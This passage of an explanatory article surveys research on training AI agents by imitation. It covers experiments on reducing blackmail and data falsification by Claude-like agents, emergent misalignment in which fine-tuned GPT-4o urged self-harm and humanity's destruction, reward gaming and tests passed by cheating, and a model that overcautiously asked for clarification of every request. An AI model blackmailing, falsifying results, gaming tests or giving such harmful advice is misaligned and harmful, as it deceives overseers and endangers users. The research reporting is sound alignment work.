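The team then changed how it produced the responses. It instructed the model to think about its role, be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules, then removed these instructions before training. The model behaved correctly in both sets of examples, but in the new set it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the choice. In one new example, an agent could have falsified performance data. It noted that this would be deceptive and against the rules, and planned to object to an unfair measure through the proper channels.

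Training on responses like this reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Increasing the data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, because the team got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set.

A much smaller dataset, with 3 million tokens, did just as well. In its conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one, a security specialist at a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant suggests ways to speed up approval and explains why the people responsible for the grid should set the limit. It takes no action and uses no tools, yet training on this dataset reduced misbehaviour in tests where the model had to act.

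The team made these conversations in several steps, then left out individual steps to see which mattered. Without the step that rewrote the user's question, misbehaviour was 2%, within the margin of error. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for its models, misbehaviour was 19%. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the quality of the answer.

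A model could do well on the original tests by learning to handle only that type of dilemma, so the team also ran an automated audit covering a wider range of behaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score of the experimental models, ahead of those trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The same pattern appeared in Anthropic's products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison between the experimental models is better evidence.

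Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrating the right behaviour isn't enough and that the model must learn why it is right. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second, because no comparison isolates the effect of giving reasons. The instructions behind the best responses asked for openness, honesty and deference to human decisions, so those responses probably differed in attitude as well as in how much they explained.

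The method is also still behaviour cloning. The reasons were part of the visible answer, the model's private reasoning was switched off, and the training raised the probability of recorded text in the usual way. Supporters of demonstrations can fairly say that Anthropic found better ones, but they then have to accept that a demonstration can be correct in every action, as a refund record that reads "approved, $40" is, and still teach much less than it could.

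### When the documents had little effect

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a similar experiment with a negative result. It compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AI systems chose the right action. The second was trained on the same number in which they chose the wrong one, and the third skipped this stage. All three then learned mathematics, coding and question answering through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement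 learning.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. In most conversational tests, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model that had seen neither. The three models' average scores didn't differ significantly on agentic tests, which included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating.

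One of the two main differences between OpenAI's method and the successful ones is that OpenAI's documents were about invented AI systems in invented situations. Li and colleagues' documents described the model's own spec, and many of Anthropic's discussed Claude and its constitution. OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI avoided the alternative, so a lack of reasons does not explain the different results. The amount of text does not explain them either, since Li and colleagues used far less than OpenAI.

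Second, OpenAI left out all safety training after the documents to isolate their effect, so its models saw no demonstrations of the conduct the documents were meant to encourage. Li and colleagues followed the documents with such demonstrations and found that the two stages together worked far better than either alone. OpenAI lists both a model's own spec and demonstrations of good behaviour among the things it had not yet tried. Its result is good evidence that stories about other AI systems don't reliably shape an agent's conduct by themselves, but it has little bearing on whether an explanation helps a model interpret later demonstrations.

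A follow-up at Google DeepMind in June 2026 did combine the two. Its researchers wrote a short list of good traits for Gemini 3 Flash, then produced documents that described a Gemini with these traits and conversations that demonstrated them. They ran the model through four safety tests that differed from this training. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to endorse a delusion. Training on the conversations improved results on all four tests, and training on the documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the benefit of the conversations.

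The researchers spent many weeks working with the documents without a positive result, and their early attempts often damaged the model's other abilities. The documents were better than conversations at teaching the model to list its values, but early versions of the model could list them without acting on them. Together with the trading-clerk experiment, this suggests that explanation is a useful but unreliable supplement to demonstrations.

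### When a lesson spreads too far

The DeepMind project also ran into underspecification from the opposite direction. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification of unclear requests, so they gave it many examples of such requests followed by a clarifying question. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the user asked what 1+1 was.

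The examples fitted two rules, "ask if the request is unclear" and "always ask". Only examples of clear requests answered directly could have shown which rule was intended. Similarly, a refund agent trained only on cases where staff asked for a photograph might ask for one when a customer just wanted to know the opening hours. The team later found that mixing in ordinary training conversations helped prevent this kind of overgeneralisation.

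A more alarming case is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security weakness. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get money and argued for wiping out humanity.

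Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) both describe. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and training on insecure code did not either when the request made clear that it was for an educational purpose. The second control closely resembles the cheese experiment, since the demonstrated behaviour was still insecure code, but the context gave a different reason for it and the model generalised differently.

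Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same spread after training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, so a quick read of the training data could miss the more harmful examples.

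However, a language model wrote all of this advice. When the team used bad data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A shop whose staff sometimes broke its refund rules would therefore face less risk than the code experiments might suggest. Researchers have also seen misalignment spread from reward gaming, where the model learns from its own attempts.

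### Why the broad reading sometimes wins

Examples of insecure code fit both a narrow rule, "write unsafe programs", and a broad one, "act against the user". To find out why a model trained on such code can learn the broad rule, Wang and colleagues used a tool that separates GPT-4o's internal activity into recognisable patterns. They found that a pattern associated with toxic characters was more active after the harmful training. Strengthening this pattern in the original model caused misbehaviour, and weakening it in the retrained models suppressed the misbehaviour.

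On this account, the model already has a representation of a malicious character from pretraining, and fine-tuning only has to strengthen it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of similar patterns in four other models. The documents most closely connected to these patterns included stories about villains and domination. *Follow the Gradient* describes another explanation, that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and gives a lower loss. In both explanations, as in the refund calculation, what the model learned earlier can favour the wrong rule when the examples fit two.

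Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that harmful training makes a model switch to an evil character. Before the training, they measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the model's internal representation. After it, the model tended to give more harmful answers to the closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Turning advice into code, or code into advice, while keeping the same content cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. When the researchers instead told a model to play an evil character, distance made no such difference. If they are right, harmful behaviour spreads mainly to situations the model represents as similar to its training examples, so a refund agent's bad habits would probably reach other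 customer conversations first.

The size of the effect is hard to measure. Many studies use only about 50 test questions, and some use fewer than ten. Domingues and colleagues note that the measured rate depends on the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. They tested eight models on 13 harmful datasets with about 3,200 questions, and compared nearly all the results with those of models trained on good answers to the same prompts. The comparison models showed almost no misalignment, so the effect isn't caused just by fine-tuning or leading questions. But models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

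Claims about how easily the damage can be repaired also need care. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a similarly quick recovery was largely an effect of differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

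Another remedy is to ask for the unwanted behaviour explicitly during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) takes examples that teach a useful skill but also contain a bad habit, and adds an instruction that requests the habit. For instance, a program that works only on the supplied test would be paired with an instruction to write such a program. The instruction explains why the habit appears in the example. Researchers then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

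A separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested this on insecure code. The instructions used during training described the model as a malicious assistant. Without those instructions, the model no longer showed broad misalignment. But telling it that it was evil brought the behaviour back, and telling it that it wrote secure code also did so to some degree. The training instructions had limited when the model behaved badly without removing what it had learned.

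## Why the demonstrator must share the learner's environment

Contrasting examples can show which rule the demonstrator meant only if the record contains the facts that decided each case. If a clerk refunds one $30 mug but refuses to refund another because it was bought two years earlier, an agent that can't see the purchase dates learns nothing useful from the two examples.

A clerk whose replies are used to train an agent can differ from the agent in what they observe, what they can do, what they know and how well they reason. If the clerk's screen shows purchase dates and the agent's tools don't return them, the clerk's refusals look arbitrary to the agent. When a clerk writes "I've checked with the warehouse" after phoning it, an agent without a phone can copy only the sentence. A clerk who has sold kettles for ten years can name a model's usual fault from memory, and an agent trained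 on that reply learns to name a fault without looking it up. A clerk who can take a 15% restocking fee off $83.60 in their head doesn't open the calculator, so an agent that is worse at arithmetic learns not to open it either.

### Acting on a guess

Suppose the shop refunds items bought in the last 30 days, and 70% of claims meet this condition. The clerk sees the date, approves the valid claims and refuses the others without asking anything. The agent sees the same messages but no date, and nothing in the messages hints at it. If *x* is the clerk's behaviour and *h* is the hidden information, the clone learns an average over everything that *h* might have been:

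$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The clerk always approves a claim if the purchase was recent and never does otherwise. Since 70% of purchases are recent, the clone approves with probability 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7. This is equivalent to making up a date that is recent 70% of the time, then acting as the clerk would after reading it on the screen. The clone therefore approves 70% of claims at random. It correctly approves valid claims in 49% of all cases (0.7 × 0.7) and correctly refuses invalid ones in 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so it is right 58% of the time.

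| Policy | Correct decisions (%) | Average loss on the clerk's records |
|---|---|---|
| Approve 70% of claims at random | 58 | 0.61 |
| Approve every claim | 70 | Infinite |
| Ask for the receipt, then decide | 100 | Infinite |

The loss is infinite for the two better policies because each gives zero probability to something the clerk did. Training therefore favours the worst of the three, and more records of the same kind don't change this. The shop could set the agent to always take its most probable action, which would raise its accuracy to 70%, but the agent still wouldn't ask for the receipt.

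This clone is miscalibrated, meaning its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. It words its refusals as firmly as the clerk did, but only 30% of them are correct. It also doesn't report that anything is missing when a developer forgets to supply a fact.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result for a language model that learns from a teacher with extra information. The student does best by matching the teacher's behaviour averaged over what that information might have been, and further training can't remove the remaining loss. Real clones may be even more certain than this average implies. According to *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), students that see one sampled answer per question tend to give less varied answers than their teacher.

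The learner can also have information that the demonstrator lacked. If clerks had to ask every customer for an order number, but new software now gives the agent that number, a faithful clone will still ask for it. The model may also gather extra information and then ignore it, because the demonstrator's decisions didn't use it. These errors are usually less dangerous than guessing, but they waste time and can make the model look less capable than it is. An agent can have both problems, such as guessing at dates and asking for order numbers it already has.

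### Treating its own guess as evidence

A wrong guess can also distort what the agent does next. In the clerk's records, every approved claim is for a recent purchase. If the agent approves a claim at random, it then treats the approval in its context as evidence that the purchase was recent, and may assure the customer that the item was bought within the 30 days.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a failure it calls self-delusion. Its simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that imitates the expert without this knowledge picks a box at random. Because the expert always found the prize, the model then predicts with certainty that it will too, although the correct probability is one half.

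The solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which are changes imposed from outside that reveal nothing about what came before them. Causal theory writes an intervention as do(*a*). For the refund agent, the two calculations are:

$$P(\text{valid} \mid \text{approve}) = 1 \qquad P(\text{valid} \mid do(\text{approve})) = 0.7$$

The first is right for someone watching the clerk, and the second is right for an agent that has just guessed.

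Ortega and colleagues illustrated the difference with five simulated slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and an expert chose the best one 60% of the time. An imitator that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs. An imitator that learned only from the payouts was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs are enough to demonstrate the mechanism but too few to measure how often it causes harm.

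Recorded demonstrations generally can't correct the error, however many there are. If the learner chooses a different action from the recorded one, the rest of that record no longer applies. Another record that starts with the learner's action may come from a case with different hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues' training method needs an expert who watches the learner act and says what they would have done at each step. This feedback could stop the refund agent from trusting its own approvals. But if the expert can see the purchase date, they will never ask for a receipt, so the agent still won't learn to ask.

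The effect is small when the agent's observations reveal the hidden facts, as they would if customers usually said when they bought the item.

### When the learner sees too much

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows that giving an agent more information can make imitation worse. In its example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. It predicts the driver's recorded actions well but fails on the road, while a network that can't see the dashboard learns to watch for pedestrians. A refund database could mislead an agent in the same way if it has a "refund pending" field that appears when a clerk starts a payment. An agent that learns to pay only when it sees this field will never start a payment.

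De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to what the learner saw in simple control tasks and Atari games. Learners with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it or never caught up. In Pong, the extra information made the learner better at predicting the demonstrator's moves but worse at playing the game. They also cite a driving simulation in which a policy that could see the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that couldn't, but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). A low loss on held-out demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that the learner is acting for the right reasons.

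"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" proposes training one network to act under many assumptions about which inputs matter. The right assumption is then found either by asking an expert about situations where the resulting policies disagree, or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. The developer therefore needs recordings and either an expert to question or an environment to run the policies in.

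Later researchers studied a common form of the problem in which the policy repeats its last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each form of the problem has so far needed either its own fix or expensive queries to an expert. It also notes a dispute over whether covariate shift is the cause, but treats the problem as unsolved either way.

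### Facts the model never knew

Showing a demonstrator and a model the same screen is easier than matching what they know, because no one can easily list what a model's weights contain. If demonstrators answer questions from memory and the model doesn't know the answers, copying them may teach it to hallucinate, or state false things as if they were true.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this question on Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it learned. When half the facts were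 unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after long training.

Replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented this fall. When training was stopped at the best point, the retrained model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. This trade-off is good for an agent that can look up what it doesn't know.

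A more recent study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), repeated the experiment with Qwen and Llama models and found a different cause for much of the damage. Learning unknown facts reduced accuracy on facts the model had known well by about 15 percentage points, while training on known facts alone did no such harm. The possible explanations were that behaviour cloning taught the model to answer whether or not it knew the answer, that the model ran out of capacity to store facts, or that new facts interfered with similar old ones.

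To separate these explanations, the researchers taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", while others had random codes. With a million places, the realistic names reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points, and the codes by no more than four. Both sets taught the model to answer questions about unfamiliar places, so a learned habit of answering should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts. Interference fits the results much better. In the original experiment, a training method that kept the model's probabilities close to those of an earlier version of itself cut the drop in accuracy from 15 points to about two, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

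This is strong evidence about forgetting, but it only partly addresses miscalibration. Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on questions that the model could answer before training, while the argument about hidden information concerns questions it can't answer. Gekhman and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Kang and colleagues that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions as its training examples responded to such questions. A shop could therefore test what its model knows about the products before training, then record its clerks looking up what the model doesn't know.

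### Solutions written with the answer in view

A demonstrator who already has the answer also leaves out steps that the learner needs. The closest controlled test is in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026). A reasoning model with seven billion weights wrote correct solutions to mathematics problems, either unaided or with a correct solution in its prompt. The unaided solutions averaged about 12,000 tokens. The others averaged about 2,000 and contained far fewer words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". Kim, Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 800 solutions of one type or the other and tested it on four sets of competition problems.

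| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Unaided solutions | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Solutions written with the answer in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

The model was trained only on its own correct solutions, so neither mistakes nor a more able demonstrator can explain the difference. Part of the damage may come from training on much shorter solutions. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests the effect of expressed uncertainty more directly, by fine-tuning four models on their own reasoning with such expressions suppressed. All four scored lower on AIME 2024, and one fell from 50% to 30%, though that test has only 30 problems.

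Using a stronger demonstrator doesn't remove the need for a shared environment. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026), a small model learned from a larger one that was given either the problem alone or the problem and its solution. The student improved in both cases, but less when the teacher had the solution.

Expressing doubt matters less when the work is repetitive. Kim and colleagues point out that a similar method, in which the teacher could see the solution, shortened answers in chemistry and quickly improved them. They argue that expressing doubt matters more when the tasks vary widely or differ from the training examples. A refund agent that rarely expresses doubt might therefore do almost as well on routine claims but handle an unusual one badly.

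Developers who train on a stronger commercial model's outputs may not see its reasoning, because some providers show only the model's actions and a summary. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses one model as both teacher and student. As the teacher, the model gets hints taken from the stronger model's actions, and training rewards it for success while keeping its behaviour close to what it would do without the hints. As the student, it gets no hints and learns from the teacher's attempts. On τ-bench's retail tasks and a travel-planning test, this method did better than fine-tuning on the stronger model's full reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. It reduces the mismatch between demonstrator and learner, but it needs a reward.

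### The browser that people and WebGPT shared

WebGPT is an early example of matching the demonstrator's environment to the learner's. GPT-3 had not learned the commands for a web browser, so Nakano and colleagues built a text-only browser in which the model could search with Bing, follow a link, find words on a page, scroll, go back, or quote a passage. Human demonstrators used a graphical version that showed essentially the same information and allowed the same actions, so each of their clicks matched a command the model could give. After browsing, the person or the model wrote an answer from the quoted passages.

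The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations, 92% of them for questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and used them to fine-tune versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion weights. People then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model-written answers. The team used around 16,000 of these comparisons to train a model of human preferences, or reward model. For each question, the reward model selected the best version's answer from 64 candidates.

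Judges preferred this version of WebGPT's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to single answers from the purely cloned model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less, winning 58% of comparisons with the cloned model. Nakano and colleagues would not expect imitation alone to win more than 50% of comparisons with the demonstrators, unless the model were more consistent than they were. If preferences combine like chess ratings, the 56% and 68% results imply that the cloned model alone would win about 37% of those comparisons. On this rough estimate, copying in a shared browser produced a useful agent, but WebGPT needed human preferences to surpass its demonstrators.

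Even with a shared browser, WebGPT and its demonstrators worked from different information. At each step, the model saw only a written summary of the current situation, whereas a demonstrator could remember pages they had read earlier, and so might stop searching because of something the model could no longer see. The demonstrators had also received guidance on which sources to trust, but the model learned few of the details. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, WebGPT relied on a poor source and answered that the power of thought could make a wish come true.

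### Supplying or hiding the missing facts

The simplest fix in the refund example is to add the purchase date to the agent's context. The agent can then learn the clerk's rule and get every claim right. This works for facts the shop knows about, but staff often use information without noticing, such as a product recall a colleague mentioned at lunch. Adding the whole database isn't safe either, because it includes misleading fields like "refund pending". Extra context also doesn't give the agent a phone or make it as good at arithmetic as the clerk.

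The shop could instead hide the date from the clerk during recording. The clerk would then have to ask for a receipt, and the agent could copy the question. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) supports this approach. Agents trained only by imitation learned how to experiment. When they could run experiments at test time, they could discover causal links that never appeared in their training data. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) suggests in its review of related methods that the riskiest information for a teacher to have is whatever most presupposes the solution. Hiding the date brings the clerk's observations closer to the agent's, but clerks still bring their own memories and reasoning ability.

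### Converting what people do on a screen

Most companies can't ask their staff to work in a browser built for training an agent. They may have screen recordings of people using ordinary software, but a developer would need to convert these into the agent's tool calls. *Can Current Task-oriented Dialogue Models Automate Real-world Scenarios in the Wild?* (Lee, Kim et al., 2022) shows why this is hard with an example in which a customer asks an email company to unblock an account. The support worker searches for the user, opens the account summary, clicks "Unblock", types a reason and confirms.

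A converter could turn these clicks into a single command to unblock the account. But the worker decided not to issue a warning after reading on the page that this was the customer's first block, and the clicks don't record what the worker read. If the converted record omits the page's text, the learner again lacks information the worker used, as with the purchase date. If it includes everything on the screen, the learner has to work out which details mattered.

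Lee and colleagues prefer that the agent use the same web or mobile interface as the staff. This removes most of the difference in available actions and much of the difference in what each can see, and the company doesn't have to build a separate tool for every task. A shared interface doesn't help when the worker relies on a phone call or a remembered fact. The recording also omits the worker's reasoning, so ten seconds of thought before a click appear as ten seconds of inactivity.

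### Turning browsing traces into written skills

Another approach is to copy the procedure instead of the clicks. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation*, argue that raw clicks transfer badly because page layouts and button positions keep changing. Their system, BrowserBC, removes misclicks and idle waiting from a browsing trace and divides the rest into subtasks. A language model then turns these into skill cards written in ordinary language. Each card describes when the skill applies, the steps, the signs of progress and completion, and how to recover from common failures. The system merges overlapping cards and puts a few relevant ones in the agent's prompt at the start of a new task. The agent's weights don't change, so this is behaviour cloning only in a loose sense.

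With Claude Sonnet 4.6 both writing and using the cards, the success rate rose from 60.5% to 81.4% on 258 tasks across six self-hosted websites, and from 32.9% to 68.4% on 152 tasks on live websites. The average number of tool calls on the self-hosted sites fell from 31.2 to 22.7. A smaller agent using Sonnet's cards scored 77% on 30 tasks, close to Sonnet's own 80%. Cards that Qwen-3.7-plus wrote from the same traces gave only marginal gains, so the method depends on a capable model to write the cards.

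The main experiments compare an agent with and without cards, but they don't compare the cards with fine-tuning on the same traces, so they can't show that writing down a skill works better than cloning it. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from human knowledge, because the paper presents BrowserBC as a way to learn from people's browsing, but its conclusion describes the input as "raw agent trajectories".

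Skill cards largely avoid the problem of the demonstrator and learner having different actions available, because each agent chooses how to carry out the steps. They can supply knowledge about a website, such as where to start and what confirms that a form has gone through. They can also include a step to check a purchase date, but only if the card's writer can tell from the trace that the date mattered. If the clerk read the date on a second monitor, it won't appear in the browser trace.

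Differences in reasoning and execution also remain. In a small study of 30 desktop tasks, the agent solved 11 without cards and six more with them. It still failed on the other 13 because of obstacles such as file-selection windows and pop-up dialogs. Agents also need to recognise when a card doesn't fit. When Jiang and colleagues made the agent follow its cards regardless of what the page showed, its success rate on the hosted sites fell from 81.4% to 77.5%.

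## Whether small errors compound, and how corrections limit them

An agent that sees everything the clerk sees and has the same tools will still copy the clerk imperfectly. Some copying errors, such as an odd greeting, do almost no harm. But if the agent opens the wrong customer's order, all its later steps may concern the wrong kettle. The clerk's records don't show how to recover from this mistake, because the clerk never opened the wrong order.

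### What a 1% error rate costs

Suppose the agent departs from what the clerk would do at 1% of steps and never recovers, so each departure spoils that step and every later one. The chance that the agent is still on track after step *t* is 0.99 to the power *t*. For an error rate ε and a task of *T* steps, the average number of spoiled steps is:

$$T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-\varepsilon)^t = T-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right)}{\varepsilon}$$

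If the agent instead recovers immediately, each error spoils one step and the average is ε*T*.

| Steps in the task | Chance of no error (%) | Steps lost without recovery | Steps lost with immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.5 | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 37.2 | 1.0 |

Doubling the length of the task doubles the loss for an agent that recovers immediately, but multiplies it by 3.4 for an agent that never does. That factor approaches four as the error rate falls. At an error rate of 0.1%, the agent that never recovers loses 1.25 steps out of 50 and 4.89 out of 100.

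Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the worst case grows with the square of the task's length. Their bound is:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here *J* is the expected total cost when each step costs between 0 and 1, π* is the demonstrator's policy and π̂ is the learner's. The error rate ε is an average over the situations that the demonstrator reached. The learner's chance of leaving the demonstrator's path during the task is at most *T*ε, and leaving it can spoil at most *T* steps, so the expected extra cost is at most *T*²ε. For the agent with a 1% error rate, this bound is 25 steps in the shorter task and 100 in the longer one. Both figures are well above the averages in the table because the bound counts every departure as spoiling the whole task.

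Covariate shift causes the problem, because the training covers only situations that the demonstrator reached. A test on held-out records from the clerk is limited in the same way, so it can't show how the agent would act in other situations.

An agent that never recovers is an extreme case. A language model trains on a great deal of text about mistakes and how to fix them before it trains on any refund records. Demonstrations can also include recoveries, as the 78 trajectories used to train LIMI did. A real agent's losses therefore depend heavily on how often it recovers by itself, which the error rate on the clerk's records doesn't measure.

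### Labelling the learner's own situations

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The demonstrator does the task, and the learner trains on the records, as in ordinary behaviour cloning.
2. The learner attempts the task. The demonstrator may take over at a random share of the steps, with that share shrinking from round to round.
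3. For each situation reached in these attempts, the demonstrator gives the action they would have taken.
4. The developer adds these labelled situations to all the earlier data and trains the learner on the whole collection.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps the version that does best on validation data.

If the refund agent pays the same customer twice, the clerk might label the correct next step as "tell the customer and ask the payments team to reverse the second payment". The training data then include a response to this mistake, which the clerks' own records lack.

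Pooling the data matters because each new version of the learner has to do well on every situation collected so far. Ross and colleagues use a result from online learning, the study of systems that must keep making decisions as new data arrive. Under their assumptions, the average error of the successive versions approaches that of the best single policy for the pooled situations. At least one version must then have a low error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. With enough rounds, the bound becomes:

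$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

The last term is a constant that doesn't grow with task length, and ε*N* is the error rate of the best single policy on the data from all *N* rounds. *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a clerk who took over could always limit the loss to five steps, a 1% error rate would add at most 2.5 lost steps to a 50-step task and 5 to a 100-step task, apart from the constant.

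This guarantee depends on how well the demonstrator can show the agent how to recover from its mistakes. If the agent sends money to a fraudster and nobody can get it back, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic again.

### When cloning escapes the quadratic penalty

Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that behaviour cloning can avoid this penalty without any corrections. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the theorem for a finite set of policies, Π. If *Q* is the average quality of a whole attempt, on a scale from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

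$$Q(\hat\pi) \ge Q(\pi^*) - \sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here |Π| is the number of policies the learner could represent, and *n* is the number of complete demonstrations. The formula doesn't include the length of the task. In the researchers' experiments, which included Atari games, the learner's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task either.

This is consistent with the older bound. Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given and ask how much damage it could do, while Foster and colleagues ask how low the error becomes after training on a given number of demonstrations. A demonstration of a 100-step task contains twice as many recorded actions as one of a 50-step task, so the learner may make fewer errors per step. If the error rate in the refund example fell from 1% to 0.5% when the task doubled in length, the agent that never recovers would lose 21.5 steps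 out of 100, about the same share as 10.9 out of 50.

The theorem depends on the log loss, which language agents already use. The log-probabilities of the recorded actions add up to the log-probability of the demonstrator's whole sequence of actions, so minimising this loss finds the policy that makes the complete records most likely. Doing so limits the difference between whole trajectories as well as the error at each step. Rohatgi and colleagues note that squared error and a simple count of mismatches scale worse with task length, even when the other conditions hold.

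Another assumption is that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If the learner had separate weights for each step, a longer task would allow far more possible policies, and log |Π| would grow with *T*. A language agent uses one set of weights throughout, so it meets this condition.

The theorem also assumes realisability, which means that some setting of the learner's weights reproduces the demonstrator's probabilities in every situation. This assumption is much harder to satisfy. It fails if the clerk can see a purchase date that the agent can't, and it probably fails when a small model copies a much larger one.

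Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee may be weak for a large model. With a million possible policies, 400 demonstrations and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the shortfall could be as large as 0.29. Halving that limit takes 1,600 demonstrations. A language model can represent far more than a million policies, so the formula is more useful for showing how the shortfall depends on task length than for predicting an agent's score.

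### When the learner can't match the demonstrator

Rohatgi and colleagues studied imitation without realisability, comparing the learner's trajectories with the demonstrator's by squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In some cases, the best policy available to the learner stays close to the demonstrator, but training with the log loss selects another policy whose squared distance is larger by a factor proportional to the task's length. Ignoring constants, if the best policy had a squared distance of 0.001 on a 100-step task, the selected policy could have one of 0.1.

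The log loss can do even worse if policies can give zero probability to something the demonstrator does. For the refund agent without purchase dates, for example, the infinite loss ruled out the sensible policy of asking for a receipt. A modified loss that uses the demonstrator's probabilities removes this extreme failure, but the factor can still grow with the length of the task.

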